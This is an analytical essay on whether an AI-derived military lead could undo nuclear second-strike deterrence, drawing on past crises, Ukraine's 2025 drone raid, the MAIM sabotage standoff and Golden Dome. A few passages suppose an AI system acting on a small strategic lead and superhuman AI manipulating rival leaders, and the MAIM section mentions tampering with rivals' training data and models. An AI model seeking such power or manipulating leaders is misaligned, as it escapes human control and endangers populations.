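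Ruiz and Preble also borrow an objection from Todd Sechser, who argues, much as Powell's model implies, that there would be no crises to explain if a known difference in arsenals always decided which side was more resolute. This is a problem for a theory of why states win crises, but it doesn't make a disarmed state any safer, because that state might concede before a crisis begins.

Other parts of the paper's argument would still hold, at least in part, if a country lost its second strike. The country could still resist with conventional forces. Threats of nuclear war over minor interests would still be somewhat hard to believe, although fear of retaliation is a large part of what makes them so. Leaders would also still not fully control all their weapons. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its commander thought that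 war had begun and ordered the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. The launch also needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer on board, and he refused. A strike aimed at missiles that can reach American cities might leave many shorter-range weapons like that torpedo in the hands of frightened officers. Those weapons could destroy a fleet or an allied port, though not the United States.

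Ruiz and Preble argue that history offers understanding rather than prediction, because each nuclear crisis happened once, under conditions that will never recur. They use this argument against scholars who draw laws from a handful of cases, but it applies equally to their own conclusion that superior powers could frighten their opponents but not compel them. That conclusion describes four crises in which the weaker side still had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed patron.

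## What could make an AI-derived advantage different in kind?

In nearly every past crisis between nuclear powers, the weaker side could have struck back. Writers who expect an AI-derived advantage to break the patterns found in those crises start from this fact. If fear of retaliation restrained the stronger states, an AI lead that removed the weaker side's ability to retaliate would also remove that restraint.

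*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that history has no clean example of such an advantage because missiles and warheads improved slowly enough for rivals to adapt their forces in time. The post imagines that the United States had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. The post predicts that AI will speed up military research enough to create gaps of that kind.

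The Soviet threats to China in 1969 come closest to a test. Downes and Glaser, drawing on work by Michael Gerson and Lyle Goldstein, report that Soviet leaders did not fear China's small arsenal because they believed a first strike could destroy it. The Soviet record is thin, so this judgement is second-hand. If it is right, 1969 is the one crisis in which a challenger thought it could disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

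That summer the Soviet Union threatened China twice. In June its bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, and China kept refusing to talk. In August its diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike. China began evacuating its cities, and on 7 October it agreed to talks without insisting that Moscow first admit that the border rested on "unequal treaties". The arsenals had hardly changed between June and August, but according to Downes and Glaser, Mao had changed his opinion of how much the Soviet Union cared about the dispute. The Soviet ability to disarm China did not bring China to talks until China also believed that Moscow might use it.

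Threats against states without nuclear weapons are another reason for caution. Those states couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons either, yet they refused the demands of nuclear-armed challengers about five times out of six. A state that had lost its missiles might also retaliate in other ways. The forum post mentions engineered pathogens, and radioactive bombs that a desperate government could set off on its own territory.

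The break might come at different points for different challengers. The post argues, in a reply to a reader, that a state that cares about its civilians would need to be almost certain of escaping harm before it used its advantage. A government or an AI system that cared mainly about the long run, and could rebuild after heavy losses, would act on a much smaller lead. An estimate based on American presidents could therefore overstate the lead that a different kind of leader would need before acting.

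### Taking what is in dispute

A challenger with nothing to fear from retaliation would still face other obstacles to nuclear coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a threat is more likely to work if the challenger can seize what is in dispute and can carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons meet neither condition. Drones, precise missiles and cyberattacks might meet both, because an attacker can use them without destroying what is in dispute or breaking the taboo on nuclear use.

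How far they would meet them depends on the demand.

| Demand | Could the challenger get it by force? | Main cost of trying |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a disputed island | Yes, if its drones and missiles could clear the island and keep the rival's navy away | War with a nuclear-armed state over a limited prize |
| Shut down an AI programme | Partly, by destroying data centres, though the researchers and their knowledge would survive | Attacks on the rival's own territory |
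| Give up nuclear weapons | Only with a disarming strike | Retaliation by any weapons that survive |
| Leave an alliance or change a law | No, because the rival's government has to act | A long campaign of punishment |

An AI lead would help a challenger most in the island case, because the rival might leave the island rather than lose it in a fight. It would help least in the alliance case, where better weapons could only make refusal more painful.

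The statistical evidence for this reasoning is weaker than one might expect. Sechser and Fuhrmann observe that most threats by nuclear-armed challengers failed, even though those challengers usually had ample conventional forces. In their data, challengers with stronger conventional forces did no better than weaker ones, possibly because strong states ask for more, as Phil Arena suggested. An AI lead that only made a strong army stronger might not make a state's threats more successful either.

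A challenger that could take an island easily would also have little reason to threaten first, since a demand gives the other side time to reinforce. It might just invade. A study of compellent threats would not count this as coercion, even though the other side would still lose the island. Downes and Glaser add that an easy conventional option makes a *nuclear* threat less believable, because the target will expect the challenger to use conventional force instead. AI-derived weapons would be more likely to replace nuclear threats than to strengthen them.

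Sechser and Fuhrmann, as quoted by Downes and Glaser, accept that nuclear weapons could provide leverage if the challenger's conventional forces were inadequate, the stakes were extremely high, or the downsides of using nuclear weapons first became much smaller. They consider these conditions very rare in practice. An AI lead could make the third condition less rare if it allowed a strike that killed few people and met little retaliation. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory would then predict more successful nuclear threats than their data show.

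### Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers

Low cost is the harder condition to meet against a nuclear-armed target, because the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The best recent evidence is Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* in Foreign Affairs, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near bases across Russia, some as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border, and launched them remotely through Russia's own mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, the attack destroyed at least ten heavy bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in total, including some that Russia used for nuclear command and control.

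Russia said in 2024 that any attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. The full article, republished by the website Kritik Bakis (2026), reports that Russia instead attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles and made no new open nuclear threats. The article describes a similar case in March 2026, when Iran targeted the reactor at Dimona where Israel produces plutonium. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but its official comments contained nothing resembling a nuclear threat.

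A nuclear power can therefore absorb a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, even after warning that it might use them. This supports the case that an AI-derived advantage could be different in kind, because it suggests that a state with an AI lead might wear down a rival's nuclear arsenal with drones or sabotage and face only conventional retaliation.

But the Ukrainian raid came nowhere near disarming Russia. Russia kept its silos, missile trucks and submarines, and its arsenal is about 4,000 nuclear weapons, according to the article. Russian leaders had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate if they waited. A government that lost contact with its submarines and missile trucks in the same hour would have that fear, so Russia's restraint in 2025 is not evidence of what such a government would do.

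Who carried out the attack probably mattered too. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had invaded it. If the United States had destroyed the same bombers, Moscow might have taken the raid for the start of a first strike. According to the article, Russia and NATO have both been careful throughout the war to avoid a direct confrontation.

The raid also did not require a lead in AI. One analyst quoted in the article put the price of a single drone at $500, and the operation depended on infiltration and surprise. It was not coercion either, because Ukraine struck without first threatening to, and Russia went on fighting. The raid is useful evidence about what it costs to attack a nuclear power's forces, but not about whether a nuclear power backs down.

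A challenger that hoped to stay below the nuclear threshold would also have to know where it was. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a state that uses its AI lead to build conventional superiority and then extracts concessions one at a time. The post acknowledges that this plan has a serious weakness, because a rival leader might tolerate a great deal of harm and then overreact to something minor. Superhuman AI might learn to predict or manipulate the rival's leaders, but according to the post, they would probably have AI advisers too.

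The Foreign Affairs article says President Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons earlier in the Ukraine war, to stop a rout of his troops in the southeast of the country. Advice from his own military and pressure from China and India seem to have dissuaded him. If that account is right, losing a battle brought him closer to using nuclear weapons than losing his bombers did, which an outsider reading Russian doctrine would not have predicted.

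### Japan in August 1945

If Downes and Glaser are right about surprise, a state that revealed an AI-derived capability during a crisis might gain more than one whose rival had known about the capability for years. Their clearest case is Japan.

On 26 July 1945 the Allies demanded Japan's unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". They did not name a weapon, and Japanese leaders could reasonably assume the threat meant more firebombing. On 6 August an atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima in the initial blast, and President Truman warned that more would follow. On 9 August a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 15 August.

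By August 1945, the United States and Japan had fought for three and a half years. Each knew roughly how strong the other was and how much it cared, and neither had given up. Downes and Glaser argue that these factors can't explain why Japan surrendered that month, so the explanation has to be something new, as the atomic bomb was.

Both the atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion shocked Japan's leaders in August 1945, so historians disagree about which did more to bring about the surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the invasion, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. Richard Frank gives more weight to the bomb. Hasegawa's own research shows that by the day after Hiroshima, most of the cabinet knew that more cities might be destroyed the same way. But the cabinet remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. His ministers obeyed him out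 of deference, since he had no formal power to overrule them. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to say which shock influenced Hirohito more, but conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role.

The dispute over whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion was decisive in Japan's surrender matters less for a forecast about AI than it first appears. Both were sudden changes that Japan had not planned for, so either way an unexpected shift in the balance led its government to accept terms it had been refusing. If the invasion was decisive, however, the case shows the effect of a new enemy and the loss of hope for a diplomatic way out, and is much weaker evidence about a weapon the other side cannot counter.

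Japan was also easier to coerce than a nuclear-armed rival would be. It was already losing the war and had no nuclear weapons, and there was no nuclear taboo in 1945 to make Truman's threat less believable. The United States had already shown that the bomb worked by using it. To prove in the same way that an AI system could destroy missile submarines, a state would have to sink some, which would start the war that the threat was meant to avoid.

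Secrecy about how many atomic bombs it had probably helped the United States against Japan. The Japanese cabinet feared many more bombs, but the American stockpile was only nine in 1946. A target that has just discovered an unknown weapon can't easily tell how many the other side has, and may assume the worst.

The effect of a surprise can fade quickly. In October 1962, after learning that American nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. When the United States still did not attack, he concluded that he could ask for more, and the next day he also demanded that it remove its missiles from Turkey. A challenger that reveals a new capability and then hesitates may lose some of its advantage in the same way.

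### Hidden weapons make poor threats

An advantage that depends on surprise must stay secret, but a secret weapon can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses weapons that work only while the enemy doesn't understand them. Its title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told the Americans. A method of tracking submarines may stop working once the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

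The owner of such a weapon has three choices. It can keep the weapon secret, which preserves the weapon's military value but gives the owner no influence over the rival. It can announce the capability without proof, but the rival will probably not believe it. Or it can demonstrate the capability, but the rival may then find a countermeasure.

The United States kept its tracking of Soviet missile submarines secret until a spy ring revealed it, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the advantage.

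Cyberattacks are even harder to use as threats. An article in War on the Rocks points out that other governments can learn a good deal about a weapon from a missile test or an air show, but planning a specific cyberattack depends on secrecy. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues, according to Good Authority, that giving enough detail to make a cyber threat credible immediately makes it much harder to carry out. If a country used AI to find a flaw in the system that carries a rival's launch orders, it could not prove this without helping the rival fix the flaw.

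Green and Long describe a possible precedent. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing, meant to interfere with the control of Soviet forces, including nuclear ones. The Americans apparently never hinted at it, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. The Soviets may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s anyway.

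Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can respond effectively. The first condition could favour a state with a large AI lead. If its systems kept finding new flaws in the rival's networks, the state could expose one as proof and hold the others in reserve. During the Cold War, by contrast, an exposed method could take years to replace.

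A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of that article, recommends this approach. The United States seems to have used it for stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence learn that the technology was effective but fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had found a counter.

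A challenger that could track its rival's submarines might prove it by handing over a list of where each boat had been the previous week. The rival could confirm the list from its own records, and the tracking method would stay hidden. But the rival would learn that its patrols were unsafe, and it could change them even without knowing how the boats had been found. Holmes notes that as Western anti-submarine technology improved, Soviet missile submarines stayed in protected waters near home, although their longer-range missiles would have let them operate almost anywhere. The list also wouldn't guarantee that the challenger could find the boats the following week.

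Secrecy causes problems inside the challenger's own government. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly or not work at all if its owner never practises with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants don't have access to the most secret programmes. They are asked to trust that these will work, which one wargamer compared to "magic pixie dust". A president might have to base a demand on a capability that most of his advisers had never examined.

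If the challenger keeps its advantage secret and still presses its demand, each government may expect the other to back down, and the result could be war. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyberattacks on an opponent's nuclear forces or command systems during a brinkmanship crisis undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

### Promises that the stronger side can't make

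In a draft on cybersecurity and deterrence, Lindsay and Gartzke take two major causes of war from bargaining theory. One is this kind of uncertainty. The other is the commitment problem, in which two sides could agree on a settlement but one can't be trusted to keep it once its position improves.

Suppose a target controls something that both sides value at 100. If they fight now, the target has a 30 per cent chance of keeping all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 10. Fighting is therefore worth 20 to the target (30 minus 10) and 60 to the challenger (70 minus 10). Any peaceful division that leaves the target with between 20 and 40 is better than war for both sides.

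The challenger offers to leave the target with 30 if it first shuts down its AI programme. Without the programme, though, the target's chance of winning a war falls to 5 per cent, and fighting is worth minus 5 to it. The challenger could then demand everything, and the target would have no reason to resist. A target that foresees this expects 20 from fighting now and nothing from complying, so it fights, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

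Even if the challenger sincerely promises to make no further demands, nothing would hold it or its next government to that promise. The problem gets worse as demands grow, because a large demand is more likely to concern the things that let the target resist later ones.

In this example the target fights whenever its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If its chance is already only 5 per cent, it gives in, however little it trusts the challenger. The commitment problem therefore predicts war when the advantage is large but incomplete, and concession when it is nearly total. Japan fits the second case. It accepted unconditional surrender, about the least reassuring demand possible, when it had almost no prospect of doing better.

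The target's decision also depends on how much harm war would do. If fighting did it 40 units of harm instead of 10, a 30 per cent chance would no longer be enough to make it resist. Nuclear war would do far more harm than that, so many targets would probably comply despite their distrust, unless compliance itself threatened their survival.

A challenger could reduce the problem by leaving the target some means of enforcing the bargain. In 1962 Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, and the Soviet Union kept the weapons that made breaking it dangerous. A state with an AI lead could demand a limit on a rival's AI programme and leave the rival's submarines alone. Reassuring the rival by giving up the AI capability itself would be harder, because inspectors would struggle to confirm that a government had deleted every copy of the software, whereas they can watch it cut up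 bombers.

### Which arguments predict more successful coercion?

Surprise is the clearest reason to expect threats to succeed more often, and at least one real case supports it. The effect would probably be limited to the first demands after the capability became known, because later targets would take it into account before entering a dispute. Non-nuclear weapons that made territory easy to seize could also bring larger gains, but the challenger might make most of those gains by force. Such weapons would make threats succeed more often mainly where the target could see that it was about to lose the territory anyway.

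If the target could no longer retaliate, that would be a good reason to stop relying on the old estimates, but a weaker basis for a new one. The stronger side would be less afraid, and most theories predict that it would then demand more. It is less clear that the target would agree to demands more often, since China ignored the first Soviet threat and states without nuclear weapons have often defied states that had them.

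Secrecy and the commitment problem, however, make threats less likely to succeed in many cases. A target that doesn't know about the capability will refuse, and one that knows may refuse because it expects worse demands later. A forecaster persuaded by all of these arguments should assign more probability to both outright capitulation and war. The overall success rate of threats could rise or fall, depending mainly on how complete the advantage was and whether the target believed in it.

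## How would the weaker side react before the advantage was complete?

An advantage gained through AI would take time to build, and the rival could use that time to adapt. In most of the crises behind the historical estimates, the state with the smaller arsenal had already spent years building and hiding its weapons, which is largely why it could still retaliate. Anyone who applies those estimates to an AI lead assumes the rival would also adapt in time.

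A rival that enlarged its arsenal, hid it better or agreed on limits with the leader would still be able to retaliate, so past crises would remain a fair guide. Other responses would make war more likely. The rival might prepare to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, or attack the leader's AI projects while it still could. It might also concede early, before any crisis began.

### Two speeds

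Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. Very rapid progress in AI could open one, but so could a slow bureaucracy or a political dispute in a threatened state.

Suppose that the leader needs *a* years before it can rely on a new capability. The rival notices after *n* years and then needs *r* years to restore its ability to retaliate. The window lasts:

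n + r − a

If the result is zero or less, there is no window. The figures below are invented.

| Capability | Leader ready (a) | Rival notices (n) | Rival adapts (r) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and interceptors, quick rival | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years | None |
| Satellites and interceptors, slow rival | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2 years |
| Software that finds trucks in existing images | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |

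If AI halved the four years in the first row, a one-year window would open even if the rival reacted as quickly as before. In the last row, the rival notices late because the leader has launched nothing the rival could see. But if the leader's armed forces needed another 18 months to test and trust the software, the window in that row would shrink to six months.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that the odds favour the defender, and evidence from the Cold War partly supports them. Soviet commanders were slow to make their submarines quieter and to change how they used them, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and a temporary vulnerability in one part of an arsenal matters much less if the other parts are safe.

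A rival can also react to a capability that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" favouring the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. Software is harder to count than missiles, so a government that feared a rival's AI lead might easily overestimate it.

### Building and hiding more weapons

In 1961 the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. By about 1970 it had more of these missiles than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054. Soviet leaders had approved some of the new missiles before the Cuban crisis, so their retreat in 1962 explains only part of the build-up. The United States lost its opportunity for a first strike long before the two sides were equal, and Kennedy had recognised by 1963 that it was gone.

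China is now expanding its arsenal in a similar way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, about 100 more than a year earlier, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. By January 2025, China had also finished or nearly finished around 350 new missile silos, most in desert fields that outside analysts first spotted in satellite images in 2021. The silos therefore took roughly four years to build, which falls within Pimpale's estimate of two to five years for the systems needed for a disarming strike, so neither side would have an obvious advantage in speed.

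A larger arsenal helps most when an attacker's failures are independent. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, its chance of destroying all of them is 5 per cent for 300 weapons, about 0.2 per cent for 600 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A larger arsenal helps much less if a single method finds every missile truck. A rival facing that danger would do better to spread its warheads among silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft, so that no single discovery exposed them all.

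Pimpale warns that enlarging the arsenal may work only in the short term, because a rival without good AI could end up spending more on each new silo than the leader spends on defeating it. Hiding weapons is often cheaper. Lalwani suggested that in a crisis the rival could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in the leader's coverage. That would be provocative, because the leader might take it for the start of a larger attack.

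Even successful adaptation has drawbacks. Winter-Levy pointed out that trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and that forces which use their radios less to avoid interception are harder to control. The rival would keep its ability to retaliate, but the competition would be more hostile and more prone to accidents.

### Faster and automatic retaliation

A rival that doubted its weapons would survive an attack could rely more on launching them on warning. That is cheaper than building a new fleet of submarines, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a malfunction and reported it as one.

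The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Such a state gains little from a faster system that might fail. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. He also links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness.

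Horowitz adds that people often trust a new technology too much at first, which makes them less likely to catch its mistakes. After some failures they trust it too little, and eventually their expectations match what it can do. The danger is greatest at the start. Algorithms for detecting a nuclear attack would be especially easy to overrate, since their designers would have to train them largely on simulated data.

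This is a serious problem for the forecast, because an AI lead would reduce the rival's confidence in its second strike. The lead could push the rival towards automation while its AI was inferior and its officers had little experience with the technology. Horowitz presents the argument as a theory that governments have not yet tested. He also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

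Automation might also make a state's threats more believable. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used survey experiments to test a more extreme version, in which a computer launches the weapons.

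Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning, and makes the final decision himself. In the third, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO attack. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

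The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the automatic-system group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. A second study of about 1,060 people dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference between the groups in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

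The third study questioned 117 members of parliament in October 2024, and each read all three versions. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are practically the same, but the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the explicit one, which left the decision to Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought backing down to one was easier to justify.

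The results suggest that automation could strengthen a threat somewhat, though the MPs' answers are mixed and answering a survey is much easier than making the decision. In the survey's scenario, Putin uses the system to protect a conquest, whereas a state facing a rival's AI lead would use it to discourage a first strike. That threat should be easier to believe, because the state would have little left to lose.

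A rough calculation shows how automation could both deter a challenger and endanger everyone. Suppose an automatic system on high alert has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of launching by mistake. Over a 30-day crisis, the risk is about 3 per cent. In the earlier bargaining example, a fully vulnerable challenger would accept a risk of only 1 per cent, so it would drop its demand. But a challenger that thought it could disable the system would have a reason to strike on the first day. This is worrying because in one scenario of the war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

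### Attacking the leader's AI projects

The rival could also try to stop the lead from growing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will not wait for a competitor to build superintelligence and use it against them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that seems aimed at dominance. They argue that great powers are already in this standoff because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

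A state could escalate in steps, beginning with espionage and then secretly tampering with a rival's training data or models. After that it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then hit the building with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and an attacker could sabotage it during construction.

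They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another how they might escalate, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a larger war, and would put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would distinguish ordinary AI services from threatening projects. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

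Critics, including the RAND Corporation analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have questioned the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government following MAIM has to decide when a software project has become intolerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps in AI capability rather than any single step. If so, there would be no obvious moment to act. Pimpale thinks that sabotage works only early, because a leader with a large lead already has the AI systems it needs. The rival would therefore have to attack when it had the least evidence of danger.

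The leader would also still have its nuclear weapons, so a state that fired missiles at an American data centre would be attacking a nuclear power while already doubting its own deterrent. Past examples of restraint involve the stronger side. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, although China could not have struck back at American cities. A weaker state would have more to fear from attacking, but it might also be more desperate.

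Quiet sabotage is more plausible than missile strikes, and Russia's restraint after Ukraine's attack on its bombers suggests that a nuclear power might not escalate over limited damage. But sabotage would probably delay the leader without ending its lead, and theft might help the weaker side more. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security, and only the fifth would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that stole the leader's models would still need chips to run them and engineers to turn them into weapons, but it would have narrowed the gap without attacking anything.

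### Agreeing limits or conceding early

A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, because only the weaker state would gain, and arms-control treaties have worked when the burdens on both sides were similar. The leading state would gain something, however, if the alternative was a frightened rival with its missiles on hair-trigger alert. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences for a related reason, since each expected the other to respond to such defences by building more missiles.

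Satellites and interceptors would be the easiest to limit because other states can count them. A ban on software that searches old images for missile trucks would be almost impossible to verify. A treaty could therefore prevent slow, visible advantages but not hidden ones, which are more likely to leave the weaker side temporarily vulnerable.

Horowitz proposes smaller measures, such as an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modeled on the Cold War agreement that governed encounters between American and Soviet ships. Such measures could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but they would not protect a rival's second strike.

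A rival that expected its position to worsen could also settle early, while it still had something to bargain with. It might accept a disputed border or limits on its own AI programme. That choice would depend partly on the commitment problem, because the leader could ask for more later. The rival could also look for a protector, as China did when it began to improve relations with the United States after the Soviet threats of 1969.

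Crisis data would not include early settlements. The leader could gain a great deal from them even if its recorded threats still failed about four times out of five.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the American plan for a national missile shield, shows how rivals react to an advantage that doesn't yet exist. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that by 2028 it should deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping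 Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska.

Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space could account for more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he would drop them if they proved too expensive, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. At present prices, even the United States may be unable to afford the orbiting shield that Pimpale expects AI to make cheap.

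Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion through a separate spending bill that Congress may not pass, and only about $400 million in its base budget, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without the extra funds. In November, a deputy director said work was continuing on money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says the Pentagon has removed five companies from parts of the competition to develop space-based interceptors, including Firefly Aerospace, whose accounts Pimpale used to estimate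 how much AI could cut costs.

Russia and China objected to the shield before it was clear whether it would work. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called it deeply destabilising, and China urged the United States to abandon it. That September, Putin offered to keep to the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the offer. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

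In October 2025 Putin announced tests of the Poseidon torpedo and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Both would go around a missile shield. Putin had presented them in 2018, before Golden Dome, as Russia's answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty on missile defences. China's silos also predate Golden Dome, so it can't have caused the start of China's build-up, though it gives China another reason to continue.

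Russia therefore took more than 20 years after the treaty ended to reach these tests, and outsiders are still unsure how close Poseidon is to service. Russia could tolerate the delay because the shield was developing even more slowly and existing Russian missiles could already overwhelm American defences. Golden Dome is also unusually easy to adapt to, since American officials publicly announce its purpose, budget and deadlines.
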